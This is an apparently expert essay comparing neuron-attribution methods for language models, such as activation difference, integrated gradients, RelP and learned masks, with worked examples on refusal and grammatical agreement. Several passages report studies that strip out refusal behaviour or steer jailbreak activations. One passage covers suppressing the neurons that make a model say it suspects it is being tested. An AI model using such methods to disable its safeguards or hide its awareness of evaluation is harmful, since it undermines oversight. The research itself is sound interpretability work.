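Memory is a more serious constraint than time. During a forward pass, the GPU can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. CNA keeps only one number per neuron for each prompt, which for Llama 3.1 8B takes about 0.9 megabytes at two bytes per number. A backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer and every token. On a prompt of 100 tokens, one copy of all the MLP activations takes about 92 megabytes, and the backward pass needs several lists of that size. This is small compared with the model's 16 gigabytes of weights, but it grows with the length of the prompt, and running all ten interpolation points in one batch multiplies it by ten.

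Attention can add much more to memory use. The slower "eager" implementation stores the full table of attention weights, which has an entry for every pair of tokens, while fast implementations never do. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 such tables each, and keeping them all for a backward pass on a 2,000-token prompt would take about 8 gigabytes.

RelP doesn't strictly need eager attention, which is slower, although Herring and colleagues count avoiding it as an advantage of CNA. Freezing the attention weights for RelP only requires stopping the gradient at the vectors that determine them, and fast implementations allow this. The code Herring and colleagues published, Nous Research's *neural-steering*, loads every model with eager attention even when the user only wants CNA, so the slowdown comes from particular software rather than from the method.

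Some of the running time also depends on how the code is written. Arora and colleagues say that their circuit-tracing code computes gradients in a series of separate calls, which leaves much of the GPU's capacity unused. A method with few passes can therefore still be slow. Learned masks need extra memory because the Adam training algorithm stores two running averages alongside each score. With one score per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, the scores and averages together take up only about 5.5 megabytes.

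With very large models, an experiment may be possible only if it avoids the backward pass. Herring and colleagues ran CNA on models of up to 3 billion parameters with RTX 3080 cards, which have 10 gigabytes of memory, and on larger models with a machine whose B200 GPUs have 192 gigabytes each. At two bytes per weight, a model with 72 billion parameters takes 144 gigabytes, which leaves 48 gigabytes free on one B200. That is ample for forward passes on short prompts but might be too little for backward passes on long ones. In that case, a researcher could save memory by storing only some of the intermediate results and recomputing the rest, which takes roughly one extra forward pass.

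### What the researcher has to prepare

The methods also differ in how much a researcher must decide before running them:

| Method | Target score | Prompts | Other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | None for the ranking | Two contrast sets | Which token to read |
| Integrated gradients | Differentiable | Single prompts or matched pairs | Baseline, path, number of steps |
| RelP | Differentiable | Single prompts or matched pairs | Baseline, rules for the backward pass |
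| Learned mask | Differentiable, or a grade with reinforcement learning | Usually matched pairs | Learning rate, training steps, budgets |

A target score for subject-verb agreement takes a minute to write down. A score for refusal is harder to write, because a refusal can begin in many ways and some replies start helpfully and refuse later.

Activation difference avoids the problem because the researcher describes the behaviour through example prompts. Nous Research reports that eight pairs are sometimes enough, although Herring and colleagues used 100 prompts of each kind for their main refusal benchmark. One of their smaller sets includes a request for code to bypass a website's authentication, and its counterpart asks for code to sort a list in Python. Both ask for code, so the contrast doesn't depend on that, but they differ in topic as well as harmfulness. Writing eight pairs takes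 a few minutes, but writing sets that differ only in the behaviour can take much longer. That care is needed because the prompts are the method's only source of information about what the researcher is looking for.

With activation difference, the researcher still has to choose a measure of the behaviour, but not until they test the neurons. Herring and colleagues ranked neurons without a target score but still needed a classifier and a grading model to find out whether ablation had worked. Postponing the choice is useful because a measure for testing doesn't need a gradient and can take the whole reply into account.

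Gradient methods can also handle refusal, given a suitable substitute target. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, the target is the highest logit in one set of tokens minus the highest logit in another, measured at the last token of the prompt. Computing it requires no generated text, but it covers only the start of the reply. A researcher could also use the log-probability of a complete written refusal, which has a gradient and covers many tokens but favours neurons that promote the chosen wording.

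To use whole replies without fixing their wording, Arora, Acharya and colleagues let a model answer harmful requests freely, had a second model grade how helpful each answer was, and used reinforcement learning to turn the grades into a training signal. The mask selected each weight from either Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or its base version, so the result is a set of weights rather than neuron activations. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values raised the score for complying with harmful requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while the score on a mathematics test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Expected gradients, trained on the same kind of grades, raised the compliance score to 59.5 but damaged the model's ability to follow instructions much more.

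So gradients can still be used when there is no single right word. But the learned mask needed 9,600 backward passes for this model, plus the time to write and grade the replies. CNA's 200 forward passes for refusal take far less compute, and this comparison is more favourable to activation difference than any comparison with integrated gradients on a grammatical task.

### When the cheaper score is worth choosing

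Computing time alone is a weak reason to prefer activation difference, because RelP avoids most of the computation that integrated gradients requires. In the example with 16 prompts, RelP takes twice as much computation as CNA, while integrated gradients takes 20 times as much. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that circuits of sparse autoencoder features chosen with RelP were about as faithful as those chosen with integrated gradients. The remaining practical advantages of activation difference are that it needs neither gradients nor a target score.

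CNA doesn't need gradients, so unlike integrated gradients it can run in software with no backward pass, which is common in programs built only to run models quickly. The researcher still needs to read and change individual activations, so CNA doesn't work through an ordinary chat interface. The advantage is also partly hypothetical so far, because very large models are often quantised (their weights are rounded to save memory) and many of the largest are mixture-of-experts models. Nous Research hasn't yet covered mixture-of-experts models and lists transfer to quantised models as something to test. In a mixture-of-experts model, a researcher would also have to decide how to average a neuron's activation when its expert didn't run.

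Even without gradients, a score can take the output into account if there is a target word. Yu and Ananiadou used the increase in the log-probability of the correct word $w$ when a neuron's contribution is added to the residual stream $r$ at its layer:

$$\log p(w \mid r + h_j w_j) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

They read these probabilities directly from the residual stream, as if no later layers followed. This misses any effect that passes through later layers, but it requires only one forward pass per prompt plus some extra multiplication. In Llama-7B, zeroing the ten highest-scoring neurons for each prompt lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. When they chose neurons by the size of the activation alone, the probability was 22.9%, slightly higher than with no neurons zeroed. They didn't test activation differences or gradient methods, so the result doesn't show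 which of the two main approaches is better. But a researcher can use this method to take the output into account without gradients, provided that the behaviour has a clear target word.

For grammatical agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model, neither advantage of activation difference matters much, because the target score is obvious and the gradients fit in memory. A slightly better ranking would also make up for the extra passes that integrated gradients needs. Checking each of the roughly 459 neurons that CNA selects separately on the 16 prompts would take 7,344 forward passes. Ten-step integrated gradients takes 304 more passes than CNA, the same number as checking 19 neurons, so it needs fewer passes overall if its ranking spares the researcher more than 19 checks.

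## Where activation difference picks the wrong neurons

Activation difference can select neurons that have no influence on the behaviour and miss influential ones whose activations hardly change. Writing all the scores in one form shows why. For a single pair of prompts, let $\Delta h_j$ be the change in a neuron's activation from the comparison prompt to the prompt that elicits the behaviour. Then

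$$\text{score}_j = \Delta h_j \times k_j$$

where $k_j$ stands for the neuron's sensitivity, the amount that the target score changes per unit of activation. The methods differ in what they use for $k_j$:

| Method | Sensitivity $k_j$ |
|---|---|
| CNA | 1 for every neuron |
| Attribution patching | The gradient at one point |
| RelP | The gradient at one point, with nonlinear operations frozen |
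| Paired integrated gradients | The average gradient between the two activations |

### When the rankings agree

Suppose neuron 1 has a larger activation difference than neuron 2, so CNA ranks it higher. Ranking by the absolute value of integrated gradients reverses the order only if

$$\frac{|k_2|}{|k_1|} > \frac{|\Delta h_1|}{|\Delta h_2|}$$

If one neuron's activation changes three times as much as another's, integrated gradients ranks the second neuron higher only if the output is more than three times as sensitive to it. The two methods therefore produce the same ranking if the output is equally sensitive to all neurons, or if it is always at least as sensitive to neurons with larger activation differences as to those with smaller ones. Neither is likely across a whole model, because sensitivity depends on the length and direction of each neuron's write vector.

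The rankings can still be similar if activation differences vary much more than sensitivities do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log|\Delta h_j| + \log|k_j|$. If the two terms are unrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_\Delta$ and $\sigma_k$ across neurons, the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\Delta^2+\sigma_k^2}}$$

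This is about 0.71 when the two spreads are equal and 0.32 when sensitivities have three times the spread.

With many pairs of prompts, there is another way to disagree. CNA averages the activation differences, whereas integrated gradients averages the products:

$$\text{mean}(\Delta h_j k_j) = \text{mean}(\Delta h_j)\,\text{mean}(k_j) + \text{cov}(\Delta h_j, k_j)$$

A neuron's activation might rise by 2 on half of the pairs, where each unit of activation adds 1 to the target score, and fall by 2 on the other half, where each unit subtracts 1. These changes raise the target score by 2 on every pair, but the neuron's average activation difference is zero.

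### An example with four neurons

Consider a model with four neurons, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the target score

$$s = 4b + 1.5\,\min(c,1) + 5d$$

Neuron $a$ doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect. The table shows how the activations change from the comparison prompts to the prompts that elicit the behaviour:

| Neuron | Activation | Activation difference | Average gradient | Paired IG | Drop in $s$ when zeroed |
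|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 → 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| $c$ | 0 → 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $d$ | 1 → 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The target score rises from 5.8 to 9.3, and the attributions from integrated gradients add up to exactly this change of 3.5. Activation difference ranks the useless neuron $a$ first and $b$, which causes most of the change, third. The top two neurons are $a$ and $c$ under activation difference, and $b$ and $c$ under integrated gradients. Returning $a$ and $c$ to their comparison values lowers the score by 1.5, while returning $b$ and $c$ lowers it by the full 3.5.

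Both methods give $d$ a score of zero, although ablating it does more damage than ablating any other neuron. In a real model, $d$ might be a neuron that helps to begin every reply, including refusals. Leaving it out isn't a mistake if the researcher only wants to explain why the model refuses one request and answers another, but the model may be unable to refuse without it. To find the neurons that refusal depends on, the researcher can run integrated gradients with every activation starting at zero, which gives $d$ a score of 5, $b$ 2.8, $c$ 1.5 and $a$ 0. CNA can't be adapted this way, because without a comparison set it would rank neurons by raw activation and still put $a$ first.

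### Encoded and used information

Antverg and Belinkov describe information like that in neuron $a$ as encoded but not used. A neuron encodes a property, such as the tense of a word, if we can guess the property from the neuron's activation. The model uses this information if changing the activation changes that property in the output. A large activation difference is good evidence that a neuron encodes something, but not that the model uses it.

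In experiments on M-BERT, the ranking that worked best for predicting properties from a few coordinates did worst in most of the interventions. Activation difference usually did best, but for English tense the stronger of the two probe-based rankings changed more predictions in the intended way. It changed 37% to 51%, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 46% for activation difference, though activation difference used only about half as many coordinates. Activation difference also had substantial side effects. In the test on Spanish gender in layer 2, about a quarter of the errors were not clean changes of gender.

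*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has a more striking example, although it concerns sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. When asked about recent events, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes declined to answer and sometimes made up an answer. The feature that best separated the refusals from the made-up answers was a form of hedging. A feature that promotes "As", a common first word of the refusals, ranked fourth because it was active on every refusal but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Pushing the model towards this feature still made a refusal opening the most likely continuation on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. An apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but equally strong pushes towards it never made the model open with an apology.

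Even the effective feature mostly controlled the opening of the reply. The model often went on to answer anyway, so only about a third of the full replies ended up as refusals. But the feature was among the eight with the largest activation differences. This result is a reason not to assume that the top-ranked feature is the cause, though the ranking could still serve as a shortlist.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) makes a similar distinction in Gemma 2 between the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. One feature was strongly active on "primary", but steering the model strongly towards it only produced repetitions of "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Features with strong effects on the output were more useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several steering methods and tasks,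 and also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best results.

### The same layers for three different tasks

Herring and colleagues reported which layers contained CNA's top 200 neurons for refusal and for two unrelated tasks, recalling capital cities and subject-verb agreement. The results for the instruct models are:

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B, last 3 of 16 layers | Qwen2.5 3B, last 3 of 36 layers | Qwen2.5 3B, last quarter |
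|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.0% | 58.0% | 95.0% |
| Capitals | 86.5% | 68.5% | 100.0% |
| Agreement | 82.5% | 57.5% | 97.0% |
| Even spread over layers | 18.8% | 8.3% | 25.0% |

They conclude that models generally distinguish kinds of content in their last layers. But if CNA picks out the same layers for refusing to help with a crime, naming a capital and choosing a verb, we learn little about any one of these behaviours from the location, which may have more to do with how CNA works.

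One likely reason is that CNA uses activations only from the last token. The sentence openings "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" both end in "cabinet", so activations at that word can't differ until attention has brought in information from "key" or "keys". If this happens late in the model, only late neurons can have an activation difference there.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found this arrangement in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, like the smaller Llama (*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, 2026). With layers numbered from 0, their circuit has ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last word in layers 14 and 15. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. A method that reads only the last word can't find the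 ten neurons at the subject, more than half of the circuit's neurons. The full mechanism is somewhat larger because a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

The ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and much less to singular ones, so activation difference would probably find them if the researcher also measured activations at that word. This is easy to do with sentences built from a template, but harder for refusal, because the words that make a request harmful appear in different places and a harmless request has no obvious counterpart to them.

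Yao and colleagues also found that some neurons at the last word support the correct verb and others oppose it. CNA can't distinguish them, because the sign of an activation difference shows whether the activation rose or fell, not how that change affected the output. If a researcher zeroes both kinds together, their effects partly cancel.

Differences in scale between layers may also contribute. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, two rankings that relied on weight size favoured late layers, while attribution methods selected more neurons from early and middle ones. Feng and colleagues, who divide each activation difference by its standard deviation, found a broader spread across layers in QwQ-32B. Of their top 1,000 neurons, 58% were in layers 32 to 52 of 64, and layer 40 had the most. They also averaged over many tokens and studied a different behaviour, so we can't tell how much of the contrast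 with CNA comes from dividing by the standard deviation.

### Base models have similar neurons

The late-layer pattern is almost the same in base models. In the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, the last three layers contain 82.0% of the top neurons for refusal, 89.0% for capitals and 80.5% for agreement. Herring and colleagues found that the refusal neurons in base models also have similar activation differences but little effect when ablated. If later training gave these neurons their effect, it changed their sensitivity rather than their activation differences, and CNA can't detect that change.

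This is weak evidence against CNA, since base models rarely refuse and Herring and colleagues don't report how large the activation differences were. Comparing base and instruct models is more informative for capitals and agreement, since base models can already do both. For agreement, the two versions shared only 39 of their top 200 neurons in Llama and 24 in Qwen. For capitals, they shared 29 in Llama and 58 in Qwen. If these neurons produced the behaviour, I would expect more of them to stay in the top 200 after the extra training.

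Agreement neurons can stay the same through a lot of training. At step 18,000 of Pythia-1B's training, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at the subject to account for at least half of the agreement behaviour. Of those 21, 18 were still in the circuit when training ended 125,000 steps later. The comparison with Llama and Qwen isn't direct, because Yao and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP and used a much shorter list, which probably contained fewer borderline cases. Still, the result makes it less likely that fine-tuning replaced most of the agreement neurons in those two models.

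### Neurons with large activations

The size of an activation is partly arbitrary. In a gated MLP, we can multiply the weights of a neuron's second factor, $u_j$, by 10 and divide its write vector by 10. What the neuron adds to the residual stream stays the same for every input:

$$(10\,h_j)\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\,w_j\right) = h_j w_j$$

The model's outputs are identical, but the neuron's activation difference is now ten times as large, so CNA may select it. Its score from integrated gradients doesn't change, because the gradient is one tenth as large. CNA can therefore select different "refusal neurons" in two copies of a model that behave identically on every prompt.

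Real models do contain neurons with extreme activations. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports spikes in both gated and ungated MLPs. A gated MLP amplifies large inputs because it multiplies two factors, so if both double, the activation quadruples. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the most extreme spikes occur at the first token of a text and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. The usual chat formats for Llama and Qwen end with a newline just before the reply, so CNA may be measuring activations at the kind of token where these spikes occur.

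A simple correction is to multiply each activation difference by the length of the write vector, as Chawla and Dhiman did, or to divide it by the standard deviation, as Feng and colleagues did. Both corrections cancel the factor of 10 without a backward pass, so there is little reason to rank by the raw difference. But neither accounts for whether the later layers respond to what the neuron writes, so neuron $a$ could still come first.

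### What else differs between the prompts

The contrast sets may also differ in topic. Some of Herring and colleagues' harmful prompts ask about fake IDs and explosives, while the harmless counterparts ask about paper airplanes and fire extinguishers. A neuron that responds to crime in general would have a large activation difference even if it had nothing to do with refusing.

Even with perfectly matched topics, activation difference can pick neurons that recognise harmful requests instead of neurons that cause refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) looked for refusal components only in the five layers with the largest causal effects. The researchers expected scores in early layers to reflect harmfulness instead of refusal. Researchers could separate the two by adding harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

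Feng and colleagues used a much more careful contrast and still found neurons with more than one function. To find the neurons that make a reasoning model write that someone may be testing it, they compared the sentences in which the model voiced that suspicion with the rest of the same reasoning. Only 3 of the 147 suspicious sentences from QwQ-32B contained explicit refusal wording. They then fixed the activation of each of the top 5,000 neurons at its average from the other sentences. Across all models and benchmarks in the main experiments, the share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%.

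But refusals fell too. To rule out the missing text as the explanation, Feng and colleagues looked at harmful requests for which QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Changing the 30,000 selected neurons lowered the refusal rate on these requests from 56.5% to 46.4%, while changing random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 54.5%. When they removed only the part of the change that lay along a known refusal direction, about half of the lost refusals came back, so the selected neurons had also been writing to that direction.

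A gradient might not prevent this, because a neuron that promotes both "test" and "refuse" would score highly for either target. But with a shorter list of 1,000 neurons, mentions of a test fell sharply while refusals stayed close to normal.

### Do the safeguards work?

CNA's filter removes neurons that are very active on almost every prompt, but it keeps neuron $a$, which is inactive on one of the contrast sets. It would also keep a neuron that responds only to crime.

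Ablation can expose a bad CNA selection, because zeroing useless neurons wouldn't change the behaviour, but it doesn't show which neurons in the selection matter. In the four-neuron example, zeroing $a$ and $c$ together lowers the target score by 1.5, so the selection appears to work even though half of it is useless. This test also doesn't reveal that $b$ is missing. To remove useless neurons, researchers have to test smaller groups or individual neurons. Yao and colleagues did this with 21 candidates and could drop three with little effect on the circuit.

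Larger contrast sets reduce random error. Suppose that a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on both sets and no true difference in its average. With $n$ prompts in each set, the measured difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

which is $0.5\sigma$ for eight prompts and about $0.14\sigma$ for 100. If activations are roughly normal, one such neuron in a thousand will show a difference of more than $1.6\sigma$ with eight prompts purely by chance. One in a thousand is also the share that CNA selects. In Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron with a real but moderate difference could therefore be competing with about 459 false ones. With 100 prompts in each set, the threshold falls to about $0.47\sigma$. But more prompts don't remove a systematic difference. If every harmful prompt is about crime and no harmless one is, the crime neurons stay at the top however many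 prompts there are.

The remaining option is to multiply each activation difference by the gradient, which turns CNA into attribution patching. In an exploratory project of about 20 hours, one researcher tried this on Gemma-2-2B, a base model with 239,616 MLP neurons. The two prompts were "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with San Francisco in place of Dallas. The target score was the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin". Many neurons with a large activation difference had a tiny gradient and didn't help transfer the answer, like neuron $a$. Many others had a large gradient but almost the same activation on both prompts.

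Neuron 270 in layer 19 had both a large difference and a large gradient. The researcher copied the activations of the top-scoring neurons in that layer from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt. This raised the target score from −6.15 to −0.43 and the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. The rise in score estimated from the gradients was 7.70, and the actual rise was 5.71. When the researcher used several layers, "Sacramento" overtook "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs, in some cases with only five neurons. These successes came from layers 18 to 25, the last eight, while layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect. Using the gradient therefore didn't remove the preference for late layers, which fits the idea that this preference comes partly from reading the last token.

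The same approach worked less well on refusal. The researcher copied activations from a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, into a direct request. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the first word of a refusal scored 14.38 logits higher than the first word of a helpful reply. Copying the activations of 1,000 neurons narrowed the gap by 5.56 logits and copying those of 2,000 narrowed it by 7.47, but the model still refused. The researcher compared the selected neurons with random ones but not with neurons chosen by activation difference alone, so the results don't show how much the gradient improved the ranking.

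Multiplying by the gradient also requires a target score. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that attribution patching works well for single-token outputs but poorly for refusal, which extends over several tokens. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that a single gradient can get the sign of an effect wrong. The gradient corrects the most serious fault of activation difference with few drawbacks for agreement, where the target score is obvious. A target score is harder to choose for refusal, and activation difference is attractive there because it doesn't need one.

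## Where integrated gradients picks the wrong neurons

Integrated gradients accounts for a neuron's effect on the output, but it can still rank irrelevant neurons highly and miss important ones. A researcher has to choose a baseline, a path from the baseline to the real activations, a number of steps and a target score, and each choice can change which neurons rank highest. Published versions of the method also use different formulas, some of which give a neuron no credit if another neuron could have the same effect.

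### Baselines that credit too much or too little

Consider three neurons at the last word of "The parents". One is always active, one responds whenever a verb is likely to come next, and one detects plurals. Let the target score be the logit of "are", and suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.5 to it for all three neurons. The scores then depend heavily on the baseline:

| Neuron | On "The parents" | On "The parent" | Average on general text | Score from zero | Score from "The parent" | Score from the average |
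|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Expects a verb | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Detects plurals | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With a baseline of zero, the always-active neuron ranks first, and it would probably rank highly for many other behaviours too. Arora and colleagues found twelve such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each in a different layer. These neurons appeared in their circuits for every dataset and at many word positions. They removed all twelve by hand because always-active neurons don't seem to carry information about a particular task. They had ranked the neurons with RelP, but integrated gradients has the same weakness because both methods multiply a gradient by the distance from the baseline.

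The high score is a valid estimate of the effect of zero ablation, but setting such a neuron to zero would probably damage many other answers.

Using "The parent" as the baseline removes both the always-active neuron and the neuron that predicts a verb from the results. This is the right result for explaining why the model chooses "are" over "is", but not for finding every neuron required to produce "are".

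A baseline of average activations keeps the verb neuron in this example only because the average comes from general text. If the researcher averaged over a set of agreement sentences, the verb neuron would be equally active in all of them and would score zero again. The dataset serves the same purpose as the second contrast set in activation difference, so the researcher has to choose it just as carefully. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a later version of the knowledge-neuron method that allows a nonzero baseline.

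The baseline used to rank neurons should also match the ablation used to test the circuit. In their experiments without paired sentences, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons using a baseline of zero but tested the circuits with mean ablation. Mean ablation leaves an always-active neuron at its usual level, so including that neuron makes the circuit larger but changes almost nothing else. The mismatch may have made the circuits from both integrated gradients and RelP larger than necessary.

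A counterfactual baseline is hard to construct for refusal because common versions of integrated gradients for tracing circuits need a second prompt aligned with the first (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). Bau Lab's course page on attribution, *Week 7*, lists other baselines for text, including padding tokens, average word vectors and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

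### Paths through activations the model never produces

The path matters only when several neurons change together, because it then determines how integrated gradients divides the change in the target score among them. If only one neuron changes, the integral depends only on the target score at the two ends of the path.

Suppose one neuron, $h_1$, detects singular nouns and another, $h_2$, detects plurals. Between "The parent" and "The parents", the pair of activations goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the target score is

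$$s = h_2 - h_1 + 4h_1h_2$$

The last term is zero on both prompts, because the two neurons are never active together. Without it, each neuron would get a score of 1. But at the midpoint of a straight path both activations are 0.5, and the last term affects the gradients:

$$\text{IG}_1 = (0-1)\int_0^1(-1+4\alpha)\,d\alpha = -1, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1\big(1+4(1-\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha = 3$$

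The scores still add up to 2, the true change in the target score, so the completeness axiom holds. But the singular neuron now appears to work against the change, only because of how the model responds to a combination of activations that neither prompt produces. Activation patching can have the same problem, since patching one of these neurons alone gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), which neither prompt produces.

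The same problem arises when the path runs through the input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) interpolates between the word vectors of two prompts. A point halfway between "parent" and "parents" doesn't correspond to any word, and the model wasn't trained on such points, so it may not handle them sensibly.

Uniform discretized integrated gradients, a variant from 2024, follows a curved path that stays closer to the vectors of real words. According to Bau Lab, it does better than the standard method on sentiment analysis and question answering. This idea is harder to apply to neurons, because they have no vocabulary of valid activations. A researcher could use activations from real prompts as intermediate points, but it isn't obvious which prompts lie "between" a harmful request and a harmless one.

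### Too few steps

A computer can sample the gradient at only a limited number of points, and a sudden change in the gradient may fall between them. Suppose the gradient is 50 while $\alpha$ is between 0.145 and 0.165 and zero everywhere else, so its true average is 1. Ten points at 0.1, 0.2 and so on miss the spike, and the estimate is 0. With 20 points, one lands on the spike, and the estimate is 50/20 = 2.5, which is a larger error than with 10 points. With 100 points, two land on the spike, and the estimate is exactly 1.

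Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, found this pattern in real models. They used two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that they applied to classifying news stories and film reviews, and they attributed each classification to the words of the text. By the completeness axiom, the attributions should add up to the change in output, so they measured the relative gap:

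$$\text{error} = \left|\frac{\sum_i \text{IG}_i-\big(F(x)-F(x')\big)}{F(x)-F(x')}\right|$$

For the larger BERT on one news dataset, the error fell to within 5% in at most 100 steps for about 60 of the 100 texts, and in at most 1,000 steps for 98. But with 5,000 steps, the error was still above 700% for some texts. For one text, the error was highest with 270 steps and lowest with 870. For that text, the gradient was near zero along most of the path and changed sharply in a narrow range that the 270 points missed.

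These counts make integrated gradients look somewhat better than it is, because Makino and colleagues recorded when the error first fell below 5%, and it could rise again afterwards. The errors were also concentrated on a few words, so they could change a ranking as well as the total. To avoid this, the researchers recommend increasing the number of steps for each text until the error settles, which adds little computation for most texts.

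Arora and colleagues give a related reason for preferring RelP. They write that other researchers have found integrated gradients noisy on deep models, but they cite Makino and colleagues, who studied words instead of neurons and didn't directly test the effect of depth. The comparison between model sizes offers little evidence of such an effect. Within 1,000 steps, the error reached 5% for 98 to 100% of texts in the two BERT models, 95 to 100% in the smaller RoBERTa and 97 to 100% in the larger one.

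It is therefore unclear how often the usual five to 20 steps are too few for neurons. A researcher who moves all the neurons of one layer together can check by comparing the sum of their scores with the effect of patching the whole layer, which takes one more forward pass. If the two differ, the researcher can add steps or place them better. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Singhi and Swain, 2024) introduces RiemannOpt, which chooses the sample points to reduce the error, and reports that the method can cut computation by up to a factor of four.

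Expected gradients doesn't use a fixed grid, so over many prompts it wouldn't keep missing a spike that always occurs at about the same place.

### Averaging the gradient separately from the neuron's movement

Some versions of integrated gradients would give the wrong total even with infinitely many steps. Let $g_k$ be the gradient for a neuron at step $k$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the distance its activation moves in that step. Conductance multiplies the two at every step, while the version from Hanna and colleagues averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the whole distance:

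$$\text{Conductance} = \sum_{k=1}^n g_k\Delta_k, \qquad \text{Input-level IG} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_k\right)\left(\sum_{k=1}^n\Delta_k\right)$$

The first result minus the second is $n$ times the covariance of $g_k$ and $\Delta_k$. The two results are equal if the neuron's activation changes by the same amount in every step or if its gradient is constant, but activations usually don't change at a steady rate when the researcher interpolates the input.

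Suppose that in the earlier saturating function, $s = 1.5\min(c,1)$, the activation $c$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 2. The gradient is 1.5 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 after that. Conductance gives 1.5, the true change in the target score. The input-level formula multiplies the average gradient, 1.125, by the change in activation, 2, and gives 2.25. This violates the completeness axiom, which requires the score to be 1.5 because there is only one neuron.

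Arora and colleagues call this version of the integral "misspecified", though they consider it a reasonable approximation when the neuron's activation changes at a fairly constant rate. Because of the violation, the sum of the scores may also be wrong however many steps a researcher uses, so it can't serve as a check for numerical error.

However, the input-level formula has one advantage over conductance for choosing neurons. A neuron's activation might be the same on both prompts but rise and fall on the blended inputs between them. If the neuron's gradient also changes along the way, conductance can give it a high score based entirely on those blended inputs. The input-level formula and activation patching both give it zero, because its activation is the same on both prompts.

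Marks and colleagues interpolate the activations themselves, so each neuron's activation changes by the same amount at every step, and averaging the gradients before multiplying by the total activation change introduces no error. If all the neurons in a layer move together, their scores add up to the effect of patching that layer. But the scores from different layers can add up to more than the total change. If a neuron in layer 5 acts entirely through a neuron in layer 20, both scores include the whole effect.

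Arora and colleagues report benchmark results for the input-level and activation-level versions, applied to connections between attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B. The average circuit-model distance, where lower is better, was 0.10 for the input-level version and 0.16 for the activation-level version. The difference came from two sets of school science questions, and the versions did equally well on arithmetic and the "Mary and John" sentences. The results don't include conductance, which Arora and colleagues call arguably the most principled version, so they don't show how much the simplified formula affects the selection.

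### Neurons that can replace each other

Suppose that either of two neurons, $e$ and $f$, can supply the plural signal by itself:

$$s = \min(e+f,\,1)$$

The activations $e$ and $f$ are both 0 on "The parent" and 1 on "The parents". If they rise together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so each neuron scores 0.5. If $e$ rises while $f$ stays at 1, the sum is at least 1 from the start and the gradient is always 0. The same happens when $f$ rises while $e$ stays at 1, so each neuron scores 0, although ablating both would remove the entire effect. Activation difference, the simpler method, does better here because it gives both neurons a score of 1.

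The result depends on which neurons move together, and published versions differ:

| What moves along the path | Version | $e$ and $f$ in the same layer | $e$ and $f$ in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Conductance, Hanna and colleagues | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| All neurons in one layer | Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues | 0.5 each | 0 each |
| One neuron | Dai and colleagues, formula as written | 0 each | 0 each |

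The last column assumes that neither neuron affects the other. If $e$ helped to activate $f$, moving $e$ would move $f$ as well.

It isn't always clear from a paper which version the researchers ran. Marks and colleagues write their formula for a single unit, but they also say that the extra computation grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model, and that units which don't depend on each other can share computation. The amount of computation could stay independent of the number of neurons only if all the neurons in a layer moved together. Arora and colleagues built on the same code. Dai and colleagues also write their formula for one neuron, as does *The Knowledge Microscope*, but their short running time suggests that they moved whole layers. If so, their experiments belong in the middle row of the table.

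Moving neurons together doesn't solve the problem completely, because each gets only part of the credit. If ten neurons could each supply the signal alone, each would score 0.1. A neuron with an independent effect of 0.2 would rank above all ten, although together they cause a change five times as large. A learned mask can partly correct this because it measures each neuron's effect with many of the others already patched.

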